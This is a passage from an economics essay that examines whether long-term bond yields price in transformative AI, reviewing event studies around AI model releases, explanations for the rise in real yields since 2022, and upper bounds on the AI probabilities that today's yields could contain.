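If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI should move long-term bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with an event study, comparing yields before and after major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They found that yields fell, although under the Ramsey rule, news that explosive growth or extinction was closer should have raised them.

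MIT Sloan's summary, *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, reports that both bond yields and bond prices fell. That is impossible, because a bond's price rises when its yield falls. The error about prices reverses the meaning of the result, since falling prices would have fitted the standard theory. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought they might find growth expectations rising, and that the fall in yields was "very, very surprising".

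### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi studied model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. They counted only major updates to each company's main series. The 31 models gave 30 dates because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 came out on the same day. They preferred releases to company earnings reports because they wanted news about the pace of AI progress, not about any company's finances.

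The study measured yields from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after each release, about twelve weeks in all, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on either side. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on TIPS and corporate bonds fell too. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no differently than around random dates.

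These windows overlap heavily because 16 of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so a simple average would count the same day's change in yields several times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that relates each day's change to that day's position in every window it belongs to. If yields fall by 5 basis points on a day that comes one day after one release and five days before another, the regression uses the other releases to estimate how much yields typically change at each position, and divides the fall accordingly. Adding up the estimates for every position gives the total change over the window. This solves the problem only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together.

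### Whether chance could explain the fall

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the ten-year yield normally moves by about 6 basis points a day in a random direction. Over 30 trading days, those moves typically add up to a change of about 33 basis points. Averaging over 30 unrelated releases would still leave about 6 basis points of noise, or 8.5 if each window covered 60 days. A fall of 10 basis points stands out only a little from that noise.

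Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to judge whether the fall was larger than chance would produce. In the permutation test, a computer replaces the real release dates with the same number of random trading days in each year, estimates the change in yields around them, and repeats this 5,000 times. If 100 of the 5,000 random sets produce a fall as large as the real one, the probability of such a large fall by chance is 2%. Doubling this to allow for equally extreme rises gives a p-value of 0.04. The test assumes that release dates are effectively random within each year, which would be wrong if, for example, one company rushed out a model because a rival had just released one.

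The time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the real release dates, including their clustering, but shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release lines up with yields from another time. If the fall in yields is unusually large in the real alignment compared with the shifted ones, chance is a less likely explanation. The test assumes instead that yields behaved in broadly the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop releases after 7 July 2025, leaving 22 dates.

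They tested Treasuries at seven maturities and TIPS at five, and with that many tests some will look significant by luck. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme change across all twelve bonds with the most extreme change in each random or shifted version. With 15-day windows, the corrected p-values were 0.039 for the permutation test and 0.080 for the time-shift test. With 30-day windows, they were 0.132 and 0.150. Only the first of these four results is significant at the usual 5% level.

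Even that result is helped by having two window lengths to choose from. Andrews and Farboodi say that readers who want a single p-value for each test should double the smaller of its two, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test. For all 30 releases together, the evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive.

### Releases that brought AGI forecasts nearer

A new model can also fall short of expectations, so an average over all releases mixes good and bad news. Andrews and Farboodi separated the two using the Metaculus forecast of when somebody will announce the first general AI system. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

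Yields fell mainly around the first group. The table gives the corrected p-values:

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the date nearer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed the date back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Finding a significant result in one group but not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. A third test therefore ranks all the releases twice, once by the change in yields and once by the change in the forecast. With 15-day windows, the rankings had a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 is a perfect match, and the corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. With 30-day windows, the correlation was only 0.22 and the p-value was 0.441. The link between AI forecasts and yields is therefore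 strong over six weeks but may not last for twelve.

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17. But that probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further. Nearly all of the difference comes from the seven releases in 2022 and 2023, only two of which had pushed the AGI date back.

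### What changed from the 2025 version

The September 2025 version covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 by companies including China's DeepSeek. It compared the median change in yields over 5-day and 15-day windows with changes around random dates. For the 30-year Treasury yield, the p-value was 0.038 with the 15-day window, but the paper did not correct for the number of tests.

A result in that version also makes the fall harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi had expected yields to move more than usual around releases, in either direction, but the moves were of ordinary size and more often downwards. For the 30-year Treasury, the p-value for the size of the moves was 0.764. If releases gave investors important news about the long-term future, yields would probably have moved more.

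Andrews and Farboodi also changed how they used the Metaculus forecasts. In 2025, they found that forecast dates for an easier milestone, "weakly general" AI, moved earlier around releases, while those for the more demanding milestone showed no clear change. In 2026, they used the more demanding question to divide the releases into two groups. The July 2025 version of the paper concluded that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects on growth, but the July 2026 version presents this as one of several possible interpretations.

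### Turning the fall into beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used forward yields to estimate how much investors changed their minds. A forward yield is the yield that today's prices imply for lending in a later period. If ten-year TIPS yield 2% and 20-year TIPS yield 2.5%, investors are accepting about 3% a year for the second decade. Andrews and Farboodi looked only at lending that starts ten years from now, because AI might take that long to affect long-run growth.

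In their model, everyone shares in the economy's total consumption, and the change in the forward yield for lending from year 10 to year h is approximately

Δf = Δδ + σΔg − ½σ²(h − 10)ΔV

Here δ is the annual probability of an extreme outcome (either extinction or unlimited abundance), g is expected long-run growth, and V is the variance of investors' beliefs about growth. A change in δ or g shifts all these forward yields by the same amount. A change in V has a larger effect on longer loans, because an error in the growth rate compounds.

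Forward yields fell by 0.098 percentage points around model releases relative to other dates, and by nearly the same amount at every maturity. This suggests that uncertainty played little part. If the fall came entirely from lower expected growth, and σ is 2, investors cut their growth forecast by 0.049 percentage points a year per release. If it came entirely from a lower probability of extreme outcomes, they cut that annual probability by 0.098 percentage points. Any combination of the two that produces the same fall in yields would fit equally well.

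Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth or 2.93 percentage points in annual probability. On the growth reading, someone who now expects growth of 1.7% would have expected about 3.2% before ChatGPT. On the probability reading, investors must have started in 2022 with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, or 26% over ten years, and then lowered it by about that much as AI improved, unless they raised it again between releases. Neither reading is easy to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

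The estimates have also been unstable. In the July 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi estimated a fall of 0.132 points, but they had used the wrong sample. In the September 2025 version, they corrected it to 0.208, more than twice the current figure.

### Comparing nominal bonds with TIPS

Comparing nominal Treasuries with TIPS that mature on the same day can test whether a lower probability of extreme outcomes explains the whole move in yields. Suppose a nominal dollar due in 20 years costs 40 cents today and an inflation-protected dollar costs 60 cents. Investors then lower their estimate of the chance of extinction within 20 years from 10% to 1%. The chance that anyone will be around to use either payment rises by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, so the prices rise to 44 and 66 cents. The nominal bond still costs two thirds as much as the protected one. A lower chance of unlimited abundance would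 also leave this ratio unchanged. If the ratio changes, something other than the chances of these outcomes must have changed too.

Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio barely moved at short maturities but rose at longer ones. The rise was marginally significant for nine-year bonds and more significant for longer ones. A lower probability of extreme outcomes therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

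The rest is not necessarily due to lower expected growth. In the example, if σ is 1, the prices would also rise to 44 and 66 cents if savers expected to be about 9% poorer in 20 years. Lower growth changes the ratio only if it is connected with inflation. The most direct reading of a higher ratio, which Andrews and Farboodi mention, is that investors expected less inflation in the long run. But lower expected inflation does not explain the fall in TIPS yields, and for that part of the fall the comparison cannot separate the effect of lower expected growth from that of extreme outcomes.

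### Open-weight and closed-weight models

Nearly all the models in these samples were closed-weight, meaning the company keeps the model's internal numbers secret and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

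In the weeks after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower than before it, while after an open release it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. TIPS yields changed less, falling 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rising 7 to 9 after open ones. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. That would remove the puzzle of why investors seemed to expect less and less growth as AI improved.

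It creates another one, though, because open and closed models use much the same technology. If news about AI's abilities moved yields, releases of both kinds should have moved them in the same direction, and open models should have moved them less because they tend to be less advanced. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who benefits. An open model lets many more companies build their own AI systems, and if they borrow to do so, interest rates could rise. A closed model may leave more of the gains with a few technology companies. Open releases might also make investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. The data do not favour any of these explanations over the others.

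The difference between open and closed releases (p < 0.01) is better established than the rise after open ones, which has p-values between 0.04 and 0.08 and is often hard to distinguish from the normal trend in other specifications. Björkegren also tried dividing the models by quality, by distance from the best model available and, for open models, by country of origin, and found no meaningful differences. Trying several divisions makes it more likely that one will look important by luck, but a p-value below 0.01 would stay below 0.05 even if multiplied by five to correct for this.

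Björkegren found no clear difference in how yields moved between releases that brought the Metaculus date nearer and those that pushed it back, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. Mixing open and closed models may have hidden a difference. Among closed models alone, yields fell more when the date moved nearer, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis with 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, most of them open. Yields still fell around releases that brought the date nearer, but the result was less statistically significant.

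### Leaks, other news and the choice of dates

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Andrews and Farboodi think that information may have leaked, since outsiders often test models early. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Leaks before the window opened would make the measured effect too small. But a week's early access for a few testers cannot explain a fall that starts two or three weeks ahead. Björkegren estimates that the 30-year yield had fallen 12.2 basis points by the day before a closed release, out of an eventual 17.6. Traders may have picked up rumours about the models, or something else may have been lowering yields.

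Measuring yields over a shorter window around each release reduces the chance that other news moved them. Lustig, Kung and Paron report that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points within a three-day window around 17 releases, and by 9.0 over fifteen days. If that pattern holds with more releases, it will be better evidence that the models caused the fall than any change measured over twelve weeks.

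Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out, and investors tend to buy government bonds in a banking crisis, which lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether dates like this one drove their result by leaving out every possible set of one, two or three releases. Yields still fell around the releases that brought the AGI date nearer, but the fall was no longer significant when some sets of two or three were left out.

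The fall in yields remained significant for longer maturities when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. It also remained significant when they drew the random dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. These checks make it less likely that companies happened to release models at times when yields usually fall, but they cannot rule out that a few releases coincided with large, unusual events. The 2025 version of the paper ended its main sample in December 2024, partly to avoid the 2025 tariff announcements, but more than half of the dates in the new version fall in 2025. Reassuringly, yields fell around releases in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 separately, although each period contains few releases.

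The number of dates also overstates how much independent evidence there is. If releases within ten days of each other count as one event, the 30 dates become 23 events. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out two days after Claude Opus 4.1, so their windows are almost identical and nobody can tell which of the two moved yields.

The date of a release can be a matter of judgement. The September 2025 version dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, but the 2026 version dates it to 15 May. The earlier version listed OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, while the later one lists its preview version in September 2024. With so few events, choices like these could change the results noticeably.

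### What falling yields mean for the claim that markets ignore AI

The movement in yields after new models are released is moderate evidence that bond investors pay some attention to AI, since yields would not respond if they paid none. But a movement this size could still be chance or the result of other news. Investors also need not be expecting explosive growth, because AI that lowers inflation, holds down wages or improves the government's finances is also a reason to buy bonds.

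The direction of the response is a bigger problem for the argument from low interest rates. *AGI and the EMH* argues that either timelines are long or markets are badly mistaken, which assumes that investors who expected transformative AI soon would demand higher yields. If AI progress lowers yields, as it can in the models of Maresca and Caballero, then low yields are compatible with investors expecting a great deal from AI and provide little evidence about timelines.

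Defenders of the original argument can reply that small reactions are weak evidence about large ones. A release that makes office workers slightly more worried about their jobs could lower yields by 10 basis points, while a firm expectation of explosive growth, shared by most savers, could still raise them by many percentage points. These studies don't contradict that, because no release has convinced most investors that such growth is coming. But this reply weakens the original argument, because if modest AI progress lowers yields and explosive growth raises them, a yield that looks normal could conceal a substantial probability of both.

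Whatever caused yields to fall around model releases, those falls cannot explain why yields are higher than in 2022. Christensen and Rudebusch also found, in their own high-frequency event study, that AI news does not account for the recent rise in the natural rate.

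## Why real yields have risen since 2022 and how much AI probability they could contain

More than half of the rise in long-term real yields since November 2021 happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The 30-year real yield averaged −0.44% in November 2021 and 1.60% a year later, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By August 2026 it was about 3%, so 2.0 of the 3.4 percentage points of increase came in the first year, when probably few bond investors were thinking about transformative AI.

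The remaining 1.4 points came in stages. The monthly average yield reached 2.48% in October 2023, fell back to 1.93% by September 2024 and was 2.62% in May 2025. At the end of March 2026 the yield stood at 2.75%, the figure Halperin gave the Mercatus Center. In August the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973%, the highest at such an auction in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

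The ten-year real yield climbed faster that autumn. Its monthly average rose from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). On 3 December the yield was 2.95% (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

Real yields have been higher than this for reasons unrelated to AI. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) reports that the 30-year TIPS yield peaked at 4.40% some time between 1998 and 2001. Few of these bonds existed then, which exaggerated the swings in their yields, but the peak is still a reason not to treat 3% as a sign of something extraordinary.

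### Inflation, the Federal Reserve and the term premium

Expected inflation does not explain the recent increase in nominal yields. According to EconoTimes, the ten-year nominal yield rose by 0.96 percentage points in the year to 2 December 2026 and the real yield rose by 1.06, so the inflation investors were allowing for fell slightly. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that real yields also accounted for most of the rise in nominal yields between late February and September.

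Actual inflation was high, though. Lange reports that consumer prices were 4.1% higher in October than a year earlier, while the gap between nominal and real ten-year yields was only 2.1 points. Investors evidently expected inflation to fall, and the Federal Reserve normally lowers inflation by keeping real short-term rates high. By early December, traders were certain the Fed would raise rates that month. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributed the rise in long-term yields in mid-November to fear of such increases, and the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.91% in the week to 13 November, according to EconoTimes.

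But a campaign against inflation should last two or three years, and most of the increase is in what investors earn after that. Two-year nominal yields rose by 1.34 points over the year. A ten-year yield is roughly the average of what the bond earns in each of its ten years, so the first two years contributed only 0.27 points of the 0.96-point rise (2 × 1.34 ÷ 10). The other 0.69 points came from years three to ten, when the average yield rose by almost 0.9 points (0.69 × 10 ÷ 8).

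Before 2026, the increase was concentrated at even longer maturities. The ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to only about 1.85% in early December 2025, while the 30-year yield rose from 1.6% to almost 2.6%. Yields for lending that starts ten years ahead must therefore have risen by about 1.3 percentage points, and central banks don't set interest rates that far in advance.

Yields for such distant years may have risen because investors expect higher short-term rates then, or because they demand a larger term premium, the extra return for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. In *Q&A on the Global Bond Market Sell-Off*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) noted that 30-year yields were rising in August even as traders came to expect lower rates from the Fed. That fits a rising term premium, though traders' forecasts for the end of the year are weak evidence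 about rates in the 2040s.

Investors have had reasons to want a larger premium. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps in TIPS yields after the American tariff announcements of April 2025 and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Central banks have also stopped buying government bonds, and those purchases used to hold yields down. Yields briefly moved the other way in August 2026, when the Treasury bought back more of its long-term debt than traders had expected. TipsWatch reports that 30-year real yields fell by about nine basis points. A buyback changes how many bonds investors have to hold but should not change their view of economic growth in 2045, so yields can move even when that view stays the same.

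### Government deficits and borrowing by AI companies

Both governments and AI companies are borrowing heavily. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The American government's deficit for the year was heading for $1.9 trillion, or about 6% of GDP. Wolfers (2026), in *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, cautions that the rises in yields over years, months and days each need their own explanation.

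The dispute over which borrower matters more has become political. CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* discusses whether Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was right to blame AI companies' bonds for a fall in bond prices that August. Brooks (2026) replied in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* that this theory is popular in Washington because it distracts from the deficit. He argued that US saving and investment data point "overwhelmingly" to the deficit. Companies now invest more than they save, but by much less than during the internet boom around 2000, while government borrowing is large by historical standards.

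Brooks is persuasive about why yields are high, but less so about why they rose in 2026, because the government was already running very large deficits in 2023. Deficits can explain the recent rise only if the outlook for them worsened or investors became less willing to tolerate them, and Brooks believes investors did. AI companies' borrowing is much smaller than the deficit, but it more than doubled within a year, so its timing fits the rise better.

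Capital spending by the five biggest technology investors was on course to be about $600 billion higher in 2026 than in 2022, an increase equal to 1.9% of American GDP. Christensen and Rudebusch cite one estimate that long-term real rates rise by about 25 basis points for each percentage point of GDP added to the projected deficit, and a survey of other studies that puts the effect at 1 to 6 basis points. If companies' demand for capital affects rates as much as the government's does, a rough calculation suggests that the AI boom has added between 0.02 and 0.5 percentage points to long-term real rates. The upper figure would be a third of the rise since 2022, but the lower one would be too small to detect.

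Real yields have also risen outside America. Robertson reports that British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade, and quotes a fund manager who thought defence, energy and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI. The rise abroad weakens any purely American explanation but does not rule out AI, because investors who can buy bonds anywhere will demand higher yields in Germany if American yields rise.

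### Interest rates on days with fiscal or AI news

Christensen and Rudebusch looked for the cause of the rise by adding up the changes on particular days. They studied the natural rate, r*, measured as the average real short-term rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. They estimated it from bond prices with four statistical models, all of which remove the term premium. Two or three of the models also remove the compensation investors receive for holding bonds that are hard to trade. From its low in 2020 or 2021 to the end of September 2025, r* rose by about 1.2 percentage points on average across the models.

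They then counted only the changes within three-day windows around 52 pieces of fiscal news, 26 dates on which companies released AI models, and the meetings at which the Fed sets interest rates:

| Days counted | Average change in r* | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 points | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Around fiscal news | +0.23 | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| Around AI releases | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.23 |
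| Around Fed meetings | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.06 |

Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in r* a puzzle. Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of it, and they think even that estimate is probably too high, because they included a wide range of events. The other two kinds of news lowered r*. Ignoring the few days that belong to more than one window, r* rose by about 1.4 percentage points on days with none of this news.

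The result for AI agrees with the release-date study by Andrews and Farboodi, and the shorter windows make unrelated events less likely to affect it. The declines were spread fairly evenly over the releases. But all 26 dates are product launches. If AI raises interest rates because companies borrow to build data centres, yields should rise when those companies announce spending plans or sell bonds, which the dates don't cover. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that news about AI may reach investors gradually through earnings calls and rumours.

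They checked whether investors wait for the Fed's statements before revising their long-run expectations, which would explain why yields fell mainly around Fed meetings before 2020. If investors still did this, AI and deficits might have caused r* to rise around the meetings. Since 2020, however, r* has fallen around them.

The evidence against deficits as a cause of the rise is weaker than it seems. Brooks argues that investors want compensation for the risk of lending to an indebted government. The models are designed to remove that compensation from r*, but the real yield for lending from year five to year ten includes it. That yield rose by an average of 0.50 basis points a day in the fiscal windows, which adds up to 0.7 percentage points over 139 days, about a third of its total rise. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it is three times the effect on r*. The data also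 end in September 2025, before the ten-year real yield rose by another percentage point.

Because r* has risen in many countries, Christensen and Rudebusch suspect a global cause, such as growing barriers to trade and international investment, but they did not test this.

### The AI sell-offs of October and November 2026

Investors lost some of their enthusiasm for AI in autumn 2026, which allowed a new kind of test. If the AI boom had been pushing yields up, yields should have fallen then.

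Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, reports that on 15 October the ten-year nominal yield fell by 9 basis points and the 30-year by 10, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected, which would normally raise yields. That week, bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner had also estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn a healthy return, while forecast revenue totalled $3.6 trillion. Yardeni concluded that investors were lowering their growth forecasts, and that the earlier rise in yields had largely reflected a strong economy.

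Three weeks later, Brooks (2026) drew the opposite conclusion in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. AI shares had fallen sharply in the first week of November as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. Brooks called the sell-off a "natural experiment" and observed that long-term yields hardly moved, which he took as support for his view that investors are demanding compensation for fiscal risk. Ma (2026) brought the argument to a wider audience in *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*, with the line that yields are up "because of mounting fiscal stress, not because of AI".

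The choice of week matters a great deal. The figures in Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026) imply that the 30-year nominal yield fell by only about 5 basis points in the week Brooks examined, from 5.31% to 5.26%. But that was the last of five consecutive weekly falls, which together lowered the yield by 40 basis points from 5.66% on 5 October. AI shares were also falling during much of that period.

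Those 40 basis points also don't measure how much AI had been adding to yields. MarketWatch describes "panic buying" of Treasuries by investors who were getting out of technology shares, but frightened investors buy government bonds in most stock-market falls, whatever the cause. Yields then rose by 22 basis points in the following week, when attention turned to inflation and the Fed. The autumn's events are therefore decent evidence that the AI boom affects bond yields in some way, but not of how large the effect is.

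### Demand for capital and belief in transformation

These movements could all have happened without anyone expecting growth of 30% a year. A company that borrows $10 billion to build a data centre expects it to earn more than the interest, and the lenders only need to think that the company will repay them. Enough such loans will push up interest rates even if every lender expects the economy to grow by 2% a year forever.

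AI companies' borrowing increases the demand for savings. Belief that AI will be transformative reduces the supply, so it would raise yields even if no one built data centres.

Comparing CoreWeave's bonds with Treasury bonds helps to tell the two apart. Someone who came to expect explosive growth or extinction would pay less for both, because a fixed future payment would be worth less whoever owed it. On 15 October, Treasury prices rose. Investors were afraid that AI companies would fail to repay their debts, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that AI would make money irrelevant.

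JPMorgan Private Bank's view lies between these cases. Its strategist Jacob Manoukian said in August that bond investors might be "sniffing out a little bit of a better productivity cycle" (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Such a belief about growth would reduce the supply of savings, as the Ramsey rule describes, but the effect on yields would be small. If investors expected productivity to grow half a percentage point faster each year, long-term real yields would rise by half a point if σ is 1, and by about a quarter of a point based on the historical evidence. Manoukian offered the productivity explanation as a neglected possibility and also pointed to the growing supply of AI companies' debt.

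The distinction is less clear in practice, because some borrowers do expect transformative AI. An AI executive who believes that human-level AI is two years away will want to build more data centres than one who doesn't, so some of Silicon Valley's optimism reaches the bond market through the amount that AI companies borrow. But a lender's willingness to finance these companies is not evidence that the lender shares their timeline.

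### The most that a probability can add to a yield

The rise in real yields has other explanations, but some of it may reflect a belief in transformative AI. A simple calculation shows how strong that belief could be.

Take a bond that pays $1 in T years. If its yield without any prospect of transformative AI is r₀, compounded continuously, its price is e^(−r₀T). Now let investors see a probability p that such AI will arrive before the bond matures. The bond cannot become worth less than nothing, so the worst case for its price is that the dollar is worthless whenever AI arrives. If the dollar keeps its usual value in all other futures, the price falls to (1 − p) × e^(−r₀T), and the yield becomes

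r = r₀ − ln(1 − p) ÷ T

The last term is the most that the probability can add. In percentage points, it comes to:

| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

A given probability of transformative AI adds less to the yield of a longer bond because the same loss of value is spread over more years. The 30-year yield is therefore an imprecise measure of that probability. A 20% chance that everyone will be dead or immensely rich by the time the bond matures adds less than 0.75 percentage points to its yield. The 30-year real yield rose by more than that during 2023 alone, when its monthly average went from 1.42% in January to 2.48% in October.

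The formula can also convert a rise in yields into a probability. If transformative AI caused the whole 1.4-point rise since the end of 2022, and investors gave it no chance before then, the rise would correspond to a probability of about 34% that it arrives within thirty years. If investors already saw a 10% chance in 2022, the probability would now be 41%. For the ten-year bond, a rise from 1.6% to 2.95% would correspond to a probability of about 13% within ten years.

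Hardly anyone thinks AI caused the whole rise, and some of the part it did cause would come from demand for capital rather than belief in transformation. If that belief explains a quarter of the 1.4-point rise, the implied probability over thirty years drops to 10%. I would not put much weight on any particular fraction, since nobody has found a way to estimate it.

The probability could also be higher than these figures, for two reasons. If a dollar keeps some of its value after AI arrives, it takes a larger probability to produce the same yield. Savers may also expect AI to leave them poorer in the other futures, which makes a safe dollar more valuable to them and can cancel some or all of the effect on the yield.

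### When fast growth comes late in a bond's life

Extinction has the same effect on a ten-year bond whether it comes in year one or year nine, because nobody collects the payment. The effect of explosive growth depends on when it starts, because people need time to become rich. If growth jumps from 2% to 30% in year eight, people have had only two years of it when the bond matures. They are then 1.6 times as rich as they would otherwise have been, and if σ is 1, a dollar is worth 62% as much to them.

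Suppose investors see a 50% chance of this. The bond loses half of the missing 38%, or 19% of its value, and its yield rises by 2.1 points. The table compares that with other dates, again with a 50% chance that the event happens at all:

| What has a 50% chance of happening | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction before the bond matures | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
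| 30% growth from year 2 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 30% growth from year 5 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 30% growth from year 8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 30% growth from year 15 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 30% growth from year 25 | 0 | 1.4 |

The 30-year yield would be nearly the same whether growth starts in two years or in fifteen. The ten-year yield would differ greatly between those two cases, but it doesn't reflect anything that happens after 2036. If growth starts in year eight, the strongest signal would come from a bond with about 15 years left, whose yield would rise by 3.5 points.

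### Which timelines today's yields rule out

To test a timeline, an economist has to subtract what it would add from today's yield and ask whether the remainder is a believable yield for a world without transformative AI. With a ten-year real yield of 2.95% and a 30-year yield of about 3%, the remainders are:

| What investors would have to believe | Bond | Yield left over without AI |
|---|---|---|
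| 50% chance of extinction within 10 years | 10-year | −4.0% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth from year 5 | 10-year | −1.4% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth from year 8 | 10-year | 0.8% |
| 20% chance of extinction within 10 years | 10-year | 0.7% |
| 10% chance of extinction within 10 years | 10-year | 1.9% |
| 90% chance of extinction within 30 years | 30-year | −4.7% |
| Cotra's 2022 timeline | 30-year | about 0% |
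| 50% chance of extinction within 30 years | 30-year | 0.7% |
| 20% chance of extinction within 30 years | 30-year | 2.3% |

Nobody knows what the 30-year real yield would be in a world without AI, but past yields offer some guidance. It averaged 0.8% in 2019, before the pandemic and well before the AI boom. Its lowest monthly average since 2010 was −0.44%, when the Fed was buying bonds on a huge scale. Deficits, inflation and the end of those purchases have since given investors reasons to demand higher yields, so a no-AI yield much below 0.8% is hard to defend today. The upper limit is very uncertain. Even the four models that Christensen and Rudebusch used, which draw on prices of the same kind of bond, typically disagree about r* by around a percentage point.

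By this standard, investors as a group do not see a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, a 90% chance within thirty, or an even chance of explosive growth starting within about five years. No plausible error in the AI-free yield is large enough to hide these beliefs. An even chance of explosive growth starting in year eight looks compatible with the ten-year yield, but the 15-year yield would require an AI-free yield of about −0.5%, so it is doubtful that investors believe this either. Cotra's timeline would require an AI-free yield close to the lows of 2020 and 2021, which is quite implausible.

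A 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years, or about a one-in-three chance within thirty, is easily consistent with today's yields. A 20% chance within ten years and an even chance within thirty are borderline. An investor could hold any of these views and buy Treasury bonds at today's prices without contradiction.

Comparing ten-year and 30-year yields helps to test whether investors believe that AI will either transform the world within ten years or take generations. If investors saw a 20% chance of extinction within ten years and none afterwards, this would add 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year yield but only 0.7 to the 30-year yield. In August 2026 the 30-year yield was about 0.6 points above the ten-year yield. If investors had held this belief, the gap without AI would have been 2.1 points, which is very large given that the two yields were equal at the end of 2022. If the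 annual risk instead stayed the same after the first ten years, both yields would rise equally and comparing them would not reveal the risk.

Real yields limit the plausible probability of extinction more firmly than that of rapid growth. If the typical bond buyer is a worker who expects to lose income to AI, as in Maresca's 2026 model, even a strong expectation of 30% growth could leave the ten-year real yield near 3%.

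## How well markets have foreseen wars, disasters and new technologies

How much weight to give a calm bond market depends partly on how well market prices have predicted comparable events. Some past events share a few features with transformative AI, but none closely resembles it: it would affect everybody, it might be years away, and informed people already publicly disagree about it. Market prices have quickly reflected which companies an event would help or hurt. They have often given little warning of wars and pandemics, and there is little evidence about how well they predict events ten or more years ahead.

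### Challenger and the hydrogen bomb

In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues gave two examples of markets that seemed "eerily good" at forecasting. One was the stock market's reaction to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The news reached traders eight minutes later, and within another five minutes the New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in Morton Thiokol, one of the shuttle's four main contractors, because so many people wanted to sell. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, compared the four companies' shares:

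| Company | What it supplied | Share of sales to NASA | Largest early fall | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18% | Trading halted | 11.9% |
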